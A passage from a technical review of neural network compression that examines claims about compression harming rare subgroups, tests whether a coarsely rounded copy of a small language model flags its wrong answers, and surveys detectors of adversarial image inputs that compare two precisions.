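The share of images that switched is unclear. The larger counts can't all come from CelebA's standard test set, which has 19,962 images. When two majorities disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, and a majority can be wrong only if at least half of its networks are. The share of images that a group's majority gets wrong is therefore at most twice the group's average error rate. For the uncompressed and the 99% pruned networks together, the limit is 2 × (5.27% + 9.02%) = 28.6% of the test set, or about 5,700 images, fewer than the 8,754 reported. The counts may cover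 more of the dataset, which has 202,599 images. The 404 images from hybrid rounding would be 2% of the test set but only 0.2% of the full dataset.

### Why accuracy near 50% is weak evidence

In a two-class task, defining exemplars by a change in the modal label pushes accuracy on them towards 50%. When the majority label changes, more than half of one population gave the right label and less than half of the other did (leaving ties aside). Mild compression changes few models' labels, so both populations must have been close to an even split. Accuracy on image B is 53% before compression and 47% after it if the person is blond, or 47% before and 53% after if not. Accuracy on a mixture of such images will be about 50% in both populations.

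The 48% to 49% at 8 bits therefore follows almost entirely from how the images were chosen. Only the lower figures for heavy pruning add information, because they show that more majorities switched from right to wrong than the reverse.

The taxicab definition doesn't require a switch, but it also favours images with split votes. Chance alone produces a typical difference of 3.9 votes between two populations of 30 when networks are evenly divided on an image, and 1.7 votes when 95% of them agree. For hybrid 8-bit rounding, accuracy was 61.69% on the top 10% of images by taxicab distance and 45.65% on the top 1%. The ranking does find images that these networks get wrong, but someone with 30 uncompressed networks could also find split votes by counting them.

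### The missing control

To tell how much disagreement compression causes, we need to know how often two uncompressed populations would disagree by chance. If 60% of all networks trained in the same way would call a certain person blond, two uncompressed populations of 30 would have different majorities about 24% of the time, with ties settled at random. The figure is 50% for an evenly divided image and close to zero for one on which 80% of networks agree.

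Hooker and colleagues trained 30 networks at each compression level to separate the effects of compression from the randomness of training, but they don't report comparing two populations of uncompressed networks. Some of the 404 images might therefore have switched without any rounding. The two 8-bit methods gave nearly equal counts, and 30% pruning, which didn't reduce accuracy, gave only about 150 more. Training noise shared by all three comparisons could produce this pattern, but so could three equally mild effects of compression.

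Very small differences in training can lead to different networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment that varied the initial weights, the order of the training data and the random alterations to the images. After 64 passes through the data, varying any one of these produced as much variation between runs as varying all three. The researchers also disturbed networks partway through training. The earlier they did so, the more the final predictions differed from those of an undisturbed run with the same random seed. Hooker and colleagues began pruning after 1,000 of 10,000 training steps, so some of the disagreement they found may come from that early disturbance rather than from the missing weights.

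Post-training quantization makes it much easier to separate the effect of rounding from differences between training runs. A researcher can round each of 30 trained networks and compare it with its own unrounded copy, so that both share the same training. Another 30 uncompressed networks would then show how many images change majority label between training runs without any rounding. Hooker and colleagues describe their compressed and uncompressed populations as independently trained, so their 8-bit counts may include both effects.

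One uncompressed network may be enough to find most of these images. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, also trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, with five runs each for uncompressed and pruned networks. They counted a prediction as uncertain if its probability was between 0.1 and 0.9. The uncompressed networks were uncertain far more often on the exemplars than on the test set as a whole, as one would expect if most of the exemplars were near ties before compression. Finding exemplars also requires training many networks and has to be repeated for each level of compression, so Iofinova and colleagues recommend using the original network's uncertainty instead.

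### Which groups lost accuracy

Hooker and colleagues also claim that compression amplifies existing bias against under-represented groups. Their error rates by group are averages over ten networks, each with 95% of its weights pruned. They give no equivalent figures for 8-bit rounding, and their plot of which attributes are over-represented among the exemplars also uses pruned networks. The sexes and ages below are the dataset's own binary labels. A false positive is a person wrongly labelled blond, and a false negative is a blond person labelled as not blond.

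| Group | Error, before → after pruning | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.30% → 6.61% | 2.73% → 3.08% | 22.03% → 29.57% |
| Men | 2.37% → 2.95% | 0.93% → 1.39% | 62.65% → 67.92% |
| Women | 7.15% → 8.92% | 4.12% → 4.39% | 19.09% → 26.78% |
| Young | 5.17% → 6.23% | 2.59% → 2.67% | 21.35% → 28.57% |
| Not young | 5.73% → 7.78% | 3.18% → 4.32% | 24.47% → 33.13% |

The paper's main example is the false-positive rate, which rose by 49.54% for men and only 6.32% for women in relative terms, or by 0.46 and 0.27 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues link the difference to the small number of blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training images, compared with 14% for blond women. But only people who aren't blond can be false positives, and non-blond men aren't rare. The error rates imply that men make up about 39% of the test images, and almost none of them are blond.

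Pruning raised the false-negative rate, the share of blond people the networks miss, by 5.3 points for men and 7.7 points for women. The networks were already missing 63% of blond men before pruning, which is a serious bias, but pruning narrowed the gap between the sexes on this measure. The overall error rate rose by roughly a quarter for both sexes.

The evidence is stronger for age. People not labelled young make up about 23% of the test images. Their error rate rose by 36%, compared with 21% for young people, and both kinds of error increased more for them. The false-positive rate for older men doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%. The paper's columns for young and older women can't be used because they are identical to those for all young and all older people.

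### How far pruning studies support the claim

Whether pruning adds bias depends greatly on how it is done. The earlier work pruned each layer to the same extent. Iofinova and colleagues chose which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole network, and they trained for longer. When they trained one network to predict all 40 CelebA attributes, accuracy rose from 90.4% without pruning to 91.5% with 99% of the weights removed.

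They measured bias amplification, the extent to which a network exaggerates a link between an attribute and a group. If 75% of the people labelled as having a big nose are men, but 79% of those the network gives that label are men, the amplification is 0.04. Amplification rose little until more than 90% to 95% of the weights were removed, then rose more steeply. Adjusting the probability threshold for a "yes" prediction on each attribute almost eliminated the effects in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed. In networks with 99.5% removed, replacing the 5% of predictions on which the original network was least certain with correct labels reduced average amplification by 23%.

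By contrast, in networks trained on a single attribute, as in the work of Hooker and colleagues, pruning barely changed bias amplification for men, but the amplification was already high before pruning. For the label "oval face" it was 0.15, against 0.04 in the unpruned network trained on all 40 attributes. The training task therefore mattered more here than moderate pruning.

Medical images provide better evidence that performance drops first on rare categories. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained 30 networks on each of two chest X-ray collections, with 112,120 and 257,018 images. Average performance first fell significantly when they had pruned 65% of the weights in networks trained on one collection and 60% in those trained on the other. Performance on rare diseases generally fell by a fifth with less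 pruning than performance on common ones. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the amount of pruning needed to cause this drop was 0.61 in one collection and 0.93 in the other.

An X-ray can show several diseases, so Holste and colleagues had to adapt the definition of an exemplar. For each image, they ranked the diseases by predicted probability, once using the average prediction of the unpruned networks and once using that of networks with 90% of their weights removed. They defined exemplars as the 5% of images whose two rankings agreed least. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often among the exemplars as among the other images.

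Six radiologists then assessed 240 of the X-rays, half of them exemplars. They fully agreed with the given label for 55% of the exemplars and 57.5% of the others. They rated the exemplars 3.6 out of 5 for image quality and 2.5 for difficulty of diagnosis, compared with 3.8 and 2.05 for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, although the abstract presents them as findings. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that exemplars are also harder for people.

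Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, repeated the test with four pruning methods, two network designs, and datasets of chest X-rays and skin images. Rarer classes generally lost performance earlier and to a greater degree, though how strongly rarity was linked to the loss varied with the method. The effect is therefore not limited to pruning that removes the smallest weights. They did not test quantization.

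One likely explanation is that networks learn rare cases partly by memorizing individual examples. According to *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), some memorized training images greatly improve accuracy on similar test images. Compression may limit this memorization, which should hurt rare groups more because they have few such images. This explanation fits heavy pruning well but gives less reason to expect harm from 8-bit post-training quantization, which changes each weight only slightly after the network has learned the rare cases.

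### Rounding and subgroup errors

Recent work that measures quantization directly finds little harm at 8 bits and more at 4. *FairQuant* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, found that 8-bit networks performed about as well as the full-precision models, but uniform 4-bit rounding was unreliable. At 4 bits, TinyViT's accuracy averaged 53.3%, with 47.6% for its worst-off group. DeiT-Tiny kept an average of 81.4%, with 79.1% for its worst-off group and a gap of 5.7 points between groups. Average accuracy can therefore look acceptable while one group does worse, though this result comes from a much lower precision than Hooker and colleagues tested.

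Some people are near a decision boundary because of advice they received. If a network rejects a loan application, for instance, recourse software can look for a change that would reverse the decision, such as a lower debt. The change may take the applicant only just across the boundary, so quantizing the network could turn the acceptance back into a rejection. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) measures such failures separately for each group and proposes a quantization method that reduces them in every group by increasing the margins at the points the advice leads to.

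If compression raises a language model's stereotyping score by four points for one group and lowers it by four for another of equal size, the average stays the same. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) therefore calculates the change for each group as well as overall. An earlier study, *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), found such opposing changes in Llama-2-13B, an older model. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions designed to reveal social bias, an 8-bit method raised the bias score for age by 9.4 and lowered the score for combinations of race and gender by 1.2. With AWQ, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5. The changes followed no clear pattern across groups in direction or size, so they don't support a general rule that rounding harms whichever group is rarest.

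The result can also depend on what the researcher measures. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), rounding changed the probability of a "yes" answer by similar amounts for all groups and had little effect on which group the model favoured, but the differences between groups grew in the text the models generated.

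## Flagging a language model's wrong answers with a lower-precision copy

Hooker and colleagues needed dozens of trained networks to find fragile images. Someone who runs a single small language model on a laptop gets an answer and a probability, and without extra computation, only the probability indicates whether the answer is right. But anyone can make a second copy with little computation by rounding the weights again, more coarsely. If the two copies disagree on a question, the first copy's answer may be wrong.

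Khan and T tested this idea on two small models. The second copy added very little to the probability the model already gives. Asking the same copy again with the answer options in a different order worked better.

### Why disagreement might point to errors

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) rounded 13 language models to 4 bits with GPTQ. They grouped benchmark questions by the model's confidence before rounding and found that confidence changed most on questions where it had been low. Models also tend to make more mistakes when they are unsure, so a large change might signal a wrong answer.

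Part of this pattern would appear even if rounding disturbed every question equally, because the same shift in the margin moves a probability near 50% much more than one near 95%. The size of the change therefore partly reflects the original confidence. Since the original model already provides that confidence, a score based on disagreement is useful only if it adds information beyond it.

Low confidence is also a better sign of error on some tasks than on others. Mistral-7B, an older open model, averaged 88.5% confidence on ARC-Easy, the easier ARC science questions, and 75.4% on the questions it got wrong. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the two averages were 96.9% and 95.0%.

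There is some evidence that disagreement becomes more common on unfamiliar inputs. When Hu and colleagues ran their image classifiers on digitally corrupted images, the percentage of disagreements between the original and quantized networks rose by up to 5.28%.

Software engineers look for bugs by running two versions of a program on the same input. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, applied this method to image classifiers and their compressed copies. They altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in up to ten small steps each, looking for versions that changed the compressed network's answer but not the original's. For three 8-bit networks they found 767, 554 and 2,751 such images, although compression had changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. Further training on these images eliminated the disagreements for two networks and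 all but 167 for the third. But a new search on the repaired networks found about as many disagreements as the first.

Li and colleagues treat the original network's answer as correct and look for the compressed network's mistakes. Khan and T look for the more precise copy's mistakes, which is harder because when the two copies disagree, either or both may be wrong.

### The experiment and its scores

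Khan and T tested 8-bit copies of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions, with 3,548 from ARC, 2,850 from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and 2,000 from HellaSwag. The smaller model got 49.5% right and the larger one 67.5%. They then ran lower-precision copies on the same questions, using nine copies of the smaller model, at 3 to 6 bits with various group sizes, and three of the larger one, at 4, 5 and 6 bits.

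The models did not write out any reasoning. Khan and T took each model's scores for the option letters and converted them into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the two copies give these probabilities for a question:

| Option | 8-bit copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The simplest disagreement score is the flip, which is 1 if the two copies give different answers and 0 if they give the same answer. Here the 8-bit copy answers B and the second copy answers C, so the flip is 1.

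Another score is one minus the second copy's probability for the answer, or 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. It is graded, so it keeps information that the flip loses. If the second copy had given B a probability of 0.42 and C 0.38, the flip would be 0, but this score would be 0.58.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the two distributions as a whole, including the options that neither copy chose. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

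H = −Σ p × ln p

With four options, entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 1.386, when all four are equal. It is 1.089 for the 8-bit copy and 1.187 for the second copy. Averaging the two distributions gives 0.10, 0.475, 0.325 and 0.10, with an entropy of 1.179. The divergence is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

1.179 − (1.089 + 1.187) / 2 = 0.041

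Its largest possible value is 0.693. Khan and T also tried the KL divergence and the change in margin, but neither gave the best result for either model.

The main baseline for the disagreement scores is the entropy of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which is 1.089 in this example. Computing it doesn't require a second copy.

### Little gain over the model's own confidence

Khan and T chose the best copy and score on half of the questions and tested that choice on the other 4,199. For both models, the best choice was one minus the probability that the 6-bit copy assigned to the answer. The table gives each method's AUROC for picking out wrong answers.

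| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| One minus the 8-bit copy's top probability | 0.680 | 0.766 |
| One minus the 6-bit copy's probability for the answer | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence and 6-bit disagreement combined | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| 8-bit copy asked again with the options moved | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The 6-bit copy's score was about 0.001 better than entropy on the smaller model and 0.001 worse on the larger one. Both differences are well within the uncertainty of about 0.01.

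Combining the scores helped slightly. Khan and T fitted a logistic regression to three measures of the 8-bit copy's confidence and four measures of disagreement. On the smaller model, the regression's AUROC was 0.009 higher than entropy's (95% interval 0.002 to 0.015). On the larger model, the gain was 0.003, which could be due to chance. In a second analysis using all the questions, the larger model's gain over confidence alone was 0.004, with an interval just above zero.

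A regression may seem to improve simply because it has more inputs, so Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions from the same task with similar entropy. This kept any link between disagreement and ordinary confidence. The largest gain in 20 shuffles was 0.0012 and the average was slightly negative, compared with a gain of 0.0082 from the real scores in the same analysis. The second copy therefore adds some information about individual questions, but not much.

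It is also unclear when to expect the gain. With the smaller model, the gains were 0.020 and 0.024 on the two ARC sets, with no clear gain on MMLU or HellaSwag. With the larger model, the gain was 0.018 on HellaSwag, and there was none on the other sets.

The 6-bit copy adds so little because it is close enough to the 8-bit copy that its probability for the answer mostly repeats the 8-bit copy's confidence. The rank correlation between the 6-bit score and entropy was 0.832. If the second copy had no extra rounding, the score would be one minus the 8-bit copy's own top probability, which has an AUROC of 0.680.

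Scores that measure only disagreement did much worse. Over all the questions, the 6-bit copy's flips had an AUROC of 0.553, and its Jensen–Shannon divergence had one of 0.584. The flips' AUROC and the overall flip rate of 15.8% imply that the copy changed about 21% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Flips therefore missed most of the wrong answers, but a flipped answer was wrong about 67% of the time, compared with 47% for an unchanged one.

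### Why coarse copies point the wrong way

One might expect a coarser copy to disagree more and so catch more errors. For Qwen3-0.6B, the scores mostly got worse as the rounding got coarser. These are the AUROCs over all the questions for copies with groups of 128 weights:

| Second copy | Its own accuracy | Flip | One minus its probability for the answer | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
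| 6 bits | 49.8% | 0.553 | 0.688 | 0.584 |
| 5 bits | 47.3% | 0.583 | 0.666 | 0.578 |
| 4 bits | 36.8% | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.477 |
| 3 bits | 24.6% | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.410 |

At 3 bits the copy is no better than guessing, and a larger divergence is a sign that the answer is right. For example, suppose the 3-bit copy is so damaged that it assigns 25% to each of four options. If the 8-bit copy assigns 97% to its answer and 1% to each of the others, the divergence is 0.320. If it assigns 40% to its answer and 20% to each of the others, the divergence is 0.013. The divergence is therefore larger for confident answers, which are more often right.

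The measured correlations fit this explanation. The rank correlation between the divergence and the 8-bit copy's entropy was 0.405 at 6 bits and −0.411 at 3 bits. Reversing the 3-bit score would give an AUROC of 0.590, still well below entropy's 0.686 on the same questions.

The score was best when the second copy used 6 bits, the highest precision Khan and T tried for it. Including the stored step and minimum, that copy takes 6.25 bits per weight and the answering copy takes 8.25, and they tested nothing in between. A 7-bit copy might do slightly better, but a large improvement seems unlikely because the score approaches the answering copy's own confidence as the two copies become more similar.

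### Random noise did about as well as rounding

Khan and T ran a matched-noise control on Qwen3-0.6B to test whether rounding has a special role. In one version, they matched the noise to the typical error of 4-bit rounding in each weight matrix, and in another, to the typical error in each group of 128 weights.

| Disturbance | Copies | Average share of answers changed | AUROC of one minus the copy's probability for the answer |
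|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | 1 | 50.6% | 0.550 |
| Noise matched by matrix | 3 | 52.1% | 0.597 on average (0.531 to 0.649) |
| Noise matched by group | 2 | 61.0% | 0.511 on average (0.468 to 0.553) |

The result for rounding falls within the range of results for both kinds of noise, so there is no sign that rounding gives information about errors that noise does not. Across all 14 rounded and noisy copies, the AUROC fell as the share of changed answers rose, with a rank correlation of −0.895. The amount of disturbance mattered much more than its kind, as it did for the flip rates that Felicio measured.

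The control is weak because it used only five noisy copies, and three copies of the same kind ranged from 0.531 to 0.649. Noise of equal size also changed anywhere from 45% to 68% of the answers. The more serious problem is that Khan and T ran the control only at the 4-bit level, where the rounded copy already predicted errors poorly. The comparison would be more informative at the 6-bit level, where the score worked best.

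The combined scores are some further evidence that noise can help flag wrong answers, as rounding does. When Khan and T added each copy's disagreement to the confidence measures, the largest gain was 0.010 from a rounded copy and 0.015 from a noisy one. But only one of the five noisy copies gave a clear gain, compared with four of the nine rounded ones, and whether noise of a given size helps can depend on the random draw.

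### Moving the answer options worked better

Khan and T also asked the 8-bit copy every question again with each option shifted by one place, so that the text under B might move to C. They then used one minus the new probability of the original answer. This raised the AUROC over entropy by 0.049 on the smaller model and 0.042 on the larger one, far more than the 6-bit copy did. Adding the confidence measures raised the smaller model's AUROC further, from 0.732 to 0.742.

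Language models often favour certain option letters or positions. An answer that depends on such a bias can have a high probability and still be wrong. Rounding the weights probably leaves much of the bias in place, while reordering the options exposes it. The score from reordering had a rank correlation with entropy of only 0.472, so it duplicates the model's original confidence much less than the score from rounding does.

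Six questions from the study show the difference. Khan and T drew them at random from those the smaller model answered confidently. The 6-bit copy's score correctly flagged two wrong answers, did not flag two others, and mistakenly flagged two right answers. The columns show the probability of the 8-bit copy's original answer.

| Question | Answer | 8-bit copy | 6-bit copy | 8-bit copy, options moved |
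|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill's view of justice | Wrong | 89% | 36% | 9% |
| What determines a state's foreign policy | Wrong | 86% | 24% | 32% |
| How to fall in love | Wrong | 90% | 89% | 12% |
| Features of a developed country | Wrong | 97% | 96% | 29% |
| Water vapour in rising air | Right | 82% | 31% | 76% |
| Pouring milk over cereal | Right | 83% | 38% | 30% |

The probability fell sharply for all four wrong answers when the options moved. It also fell for the right answer about milk and cereal, so this method gives false alarms too.

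Averaging the probabilities from the first and second passes also raised the smaller model's accuracy from 49.5% to 52.3%, and averaging over all four positions raised it to 55.4%. Averaging and the error score both need a list of options, so they don't carry over directly to open-ended questions.

Moving the options makes the computer do somewhat more work. Khan and T measured this work by the amount of weight data the computer reads, with one pass of the 8-bit copy as the unit. A 6-bit pass takes 0.76 units. They didn't try the 6-bit copy with moved options, which would have taken the same amount of work as the original 6-bit test.

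### A larger model is a better use of the extra cost

One reason to flag doubtful answers is to send those questions to a better model. Khan and T used Qwen3-0.6B for every question and passed the most doubtful ones to Qwen3-1.7B, which took 3.2 units of compute for each. Sending a random 20% of the questions to the larger model gives an overall accuracy of 53.0%. Accuracy is 53.9% when entropy is used to select the 20%, 54.7% with the 6-bit copy, and 56.7% with moving the answer options.

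By this measure both extra passes help, but they also use up computation on every question. Sending 20% of the questions to the larger model costs only 0.64 units per question on average, less than the 6-bit pass that would help to choose them. Entropy is free, so the same budget can send many more questions to the larger model:

| Method of choosing | Extra cost per question | Questions sent to the larger model | Overall accuracy |
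|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit copy | 1.40 | 20% | 54.7% |
| Entropy | 1.40 | 44% | 59.3% |
| Moved options | 1.64 | 20% | 56.7% |
| Entropy | 1.64 | 51% | 61.3% |

When a larger model is available, a second pass of the small one is therefore a poor use of resources. Khan and T estimated the resources needed from the size of the weights, and did not time anything because they simulated the rounding. The gaps are nearly five points, so modest errors in the estimates would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

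A user without a larger model could use the scores to decide which questions Qwen3-0.6B should leave unanswered. If it answers only the half of the questions that a score ranks as most certain, its accuracy is 62.3% with entropy, 63.0% with the 6-bit copy and 66.2% with moved options.

### Larger models and ensembles of rounded copies

Khan and T tested only two small models from one family, because the next size up didn't fit in their graphics memory. They also used plain rounding, which does more damage at a given bit width than GPTQ or AWQ. Larger models and better methods would probably make coarser copies usable. The second pass would then need fewer computing resources, but the score might not be more informative, since the gain from combining disagreement with confidence was smaller on the 1.7B model than on the 0.6B one.

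Using more copies did not help much either. Scoring each of Qwen3-0.6B's answers by the share of four 4-bit copies, with different group sizes, that disagreed with it gave an AUROC of 0.574. Averaging the scores of the 5-bit and 6-bit copies gave 0.690, compared with 0.688 for the 6-bit copy alone.

Other researchers have had more success with ensembles, which average the probabilities from several versions of a network. Nam and Lee (2024), in *Ex Uno Pluria*, made the versions by randomly rounding the weights of one trained network. Each weight is rounded up or down to a neighbouring grid value, with the nearer value more likely. On a grid with steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10 with a probability of 60% and 0.15 with a probability of 40%, so its average is still 0.12. Repeating the process produces different copies without further training.

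Ensembling 20 copies of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMa-3, each rounded to 5 bits, improved calibration on MMLU. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.160 to 0.087, while the error rate hardly changed, going from 36.1% to 36.4%.

Better calibration does not necessarily make wrong answers easier to find. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 70% right would become perfectly calibrated if every confidence dropped to 70%, but the confidences still would not help pick out the errors. Averaging copies that disagree tends to lower high confidences, which by itself can correct overconfidence. Other methods can do this with less compute. Khan and T reduced the same gap from 0.181 to 0.014 on Qwen3-0.6B by adjusting its confidences with a simple regression,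 which needed questions with known answers but no extra passes.

Nam and Lee's comparison with random noise agrees with the matched-noise result. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to classify photographs. The average negative log-probability of the correct class, where lower is better, was 0.489 for the single network, 0.475 for an ensemble made with Gaussian noise in the weights and 0.472 for one made with 5-bit random rounding. The Gaussian ensemble was a stronger competitor than plain noise because a separate training method had estimated how much noise each weight should get.

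They also found that larger networks benefit from coarser rounding. With ten 4-bit copies, the error rate of an image classifier with 6 million parameters rose from 24.3% to 29.8%, while that of a similar classifier with 307 million parameters fell from 16.5% to 16.0%. Model size may therefore partly explain the poor results from Khan and T's 4-bit ensemble.

Noise has improved error detection more clearly where a model writes out its reasoning. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B-chat, an older model, answer each of 1,319 school mathematics problems ten times. The usual method, which chooses the model's words partly at random and treats widely varying final answers as a sign of error, had an AUROC of 0.716. Also adding random noise to the activations in the upper layers raised the AUROC to 0.761 with the same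 number of answers, and accuracy also rose slightly.

The noise seems to have added information that ordinary sampling missed, since the spread of answers from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the spread from sampling alone. Ten draws are also less subject to chance than the single copy in Khan and T's main test, and a written solution has many steps at which a disturbance can change the result. Liu and colleagues used random noise instead of rounding, so their result doesn't show whether rounded copies would give the same gain on written answers.

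## Detecting adversarial inputs by comparing two precisions

An attacker who wants a network to misclassify a photograph usually changes the pixels as little as possible, so the altered photograph often ends up just across a decision boundary. Rounding the weights shifts this boundary, so a quantized copy of the network may classify the photograph correctly. Most ordinary photographs lie further from the boundary and keep their class. If the original and quantized networks classify a photograph differently, an attacker might therefore have altered it.

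The four-weight neuron from the first section, which outputs "yes" when its score exceeds 0.25, illustrates this. Starting from the input (1, 1, 1, 1), an attacker can raise the score by increasing the inputs that have positive weights and decreasing the others by the same amount.

| Change to each input | Full-precision score | 4-bit score | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.2000 | No, no |
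| 0.055 | 0.2517 | 0.2495 | Yes, no |
| 0.10 | 0.2940 | 0.2900 | Yes, yes |

Comparing the answers catches the change of 0.055 but misses the larger one. The method works best against attackers who stop as soon as they have fooled the network.

### Rounding the input instead of the network

An older method, feature squeezing, simplifies the image and leaves the network unchanged. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran a classifier on an image and on simplified versions of it. One kind rounds each colour channel to fewer than the usual 8 bits. Another smooths the image, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of a small patch around it.

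If the classifier gives class i a probability of pᵢ for the original image and qᵢ for the simplified one, the score is:

score = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

This score is twice the total variation distance, so it ranges from 0 to 2. When there are several simplified versions, the detector uses the largest score. Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceeded it, which required no adversarial examples.

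Rounding works well on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On a scale from 0 to 1, rounding to one bit turns everything below 0.5 black and the rest white. An attacker can change a pixel of 0.1 by 0.3 without affecting the rounded image. Against one attack, rounding raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100%, while its accuracy on unaltered digits fell only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

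The best combinations of simplified versions detected 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, and raised false alarms on about 5% of ordinary images. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2018), a conference poster on the same work, also gives AUROCs of 0.994, 0.957 and 0.942.

Rounding alone did much worse on colour photographs:

| Bits per colour channel | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Attacks detected on CIFAR-10 | Attacks detected on ImageNet |
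|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 30.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 44.6% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 1.78 | 40.9% | 75.1% |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.2% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 1.9997 | 1.3% | 8.3% |

Coarse rounding fails because it forces the detection threshold too high. Rounding to one bit completely changes the classifier's predictions for many ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so keeping false alarms to 5% requires a threshold almost at the maximum score of 2, which few attacks can exceed. Khan and T had a similar problem with their 3-bit copy.

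Smoothing accounted for most of the detections on photographs. A median filter alone detected 83.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10, and adding 5-bit rounding and a second kind of smoothing raised this by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the median filter alone detected 81.6%. The headline figures are therefore weak evidence that rounding detects attacks, except on images as simple as MNIST's.

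The detection rate also varied with the attack. The combined CIFAR-10 detector caught 98% to 100% of the examples made with the Carlini–Wagner attacks, which search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. It caught only 20.8% of those made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the network's error. Xu and colleagues note that the network often gives its wrong answer to an FGSM example with low confidence, which may keep the score below the threshold. Each of these rates comes from about 50 images.

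Even a false-alarm rate of 5% can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in every 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 images, the ImageNet detector would flag about 86 of the 100 attacks and about 5,000 ordinary images, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be attacks.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review, describes a simpler version of the method that rounds and smooths the image and flags it if the predicted class changes.

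### Training a detector on the difference

Summing the differences into one number discards information about which classes' scores rose and which fell. Koo, Roth and Bagchi (2019), in *HAWKEYE*, kept the whole list of differences and trained a small four-layer network to recognise the patterns that attacks leave in it. They also used the classifier's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them.

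Experiments by Koo and colleagues show that the rounding step has to suit the size of the attack. With a step of 16 brightness levels out of 256, their MNIST detector caught all FGSM attacks that changed pixels by 8 levels, but only 7.2% of those that changed them by 16. The detector rounds each pixel down to the nearest grid value, so a black pixel raised by 8 levels returns to black, while one raised by 16 keeps the whole change, which leaves the rounded image as misleading as the unrounded one.

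A larger step isn't always better, because rounding can also enlarge a change. With a step of 64, brightness levels of 126 and 134 round down to 64 and 128, so a change of 8 grows to 64. If brightness levels are evenly spread, a change of 8 crosses a grid value in one pixel out of eight and disappears in the other seven.

HAWKEYE had an AUROC of 0.99 on MNIST and 0.97 on ImageNet, compared with 0.96 and 0.43 for feature squeezing. An AUROC of 0.43 is worse than guessing and far below the 0.942 that Xu and colleagues report, but the two tests used different attacks. Koo and colleagues tested only FGSM and a version that repeats it in small steps, and feature squeezing had already done badly against both. They also trained HAWKEYE on FGSM examples, whereas feature squeezing isn't trained on attacks. The comparison therefore shows that a trained detector can be good at recognising the kind of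 attack it was trained on, but gives little evidence of how well it would detect other kinds.

At a step of 64, HAWKEYE wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary MNIST images and 18.2% of ImageNet ones. Requiring a second detector with a step of 128 to agree reduced these false-alarm rates to 0.2% and 8.8%. The two detectors tended to flag the same ImageNet photographs, since independent mistakes would have lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The stricter rule also missed more small changes. On ImageNet, about 40% of the attacks that changed pixels by two levels both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

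HAWKEYE also flagged about 80% of the ImageNet photographs that Koo and colleagues had darkened, partly covered with noise or speckled with black dots. They count this as a benefit because such damage can also mislead a classifier. But an alarm doesn't show whether an attacker or a dirty lens changed the image.

### Comparing two networks

In January 2019, IBM filed a patent application for a detector that compares networks of different precision. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Input Identification Using Reduced Precision Deep Neural Networks*, describe the following procedure:

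1. Give the same input to two networks, for example one at 32 bits and one at 8 bits.
2. Take a feature vector, a list of numbers computed from the input, from each network.
3. Calculate a measure of the difference between the two vectors.
4. Discard the input as adversarial if the difference exceeds a threshold, and classify it otherwise.

The design may use more than two networks, and a network may use different formats in different layers. One example network has six layers. The first and last use a 16-bit floating-point format, and the layers in between use formats of 2 to 8 bits. Chen and colleagues propose encrypting the low-precision networks so that users, including attackers, don't know which formats they contain.

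The patent applicants assert that networks of different precision respond similarly to ordinary inputs and very differently to adversarial ones. The application contains no experiments, datasets or detection rates, so it isn't evidence that the method detects attacks. It also doesn't specify how to measure the difference or where to set the threshold.

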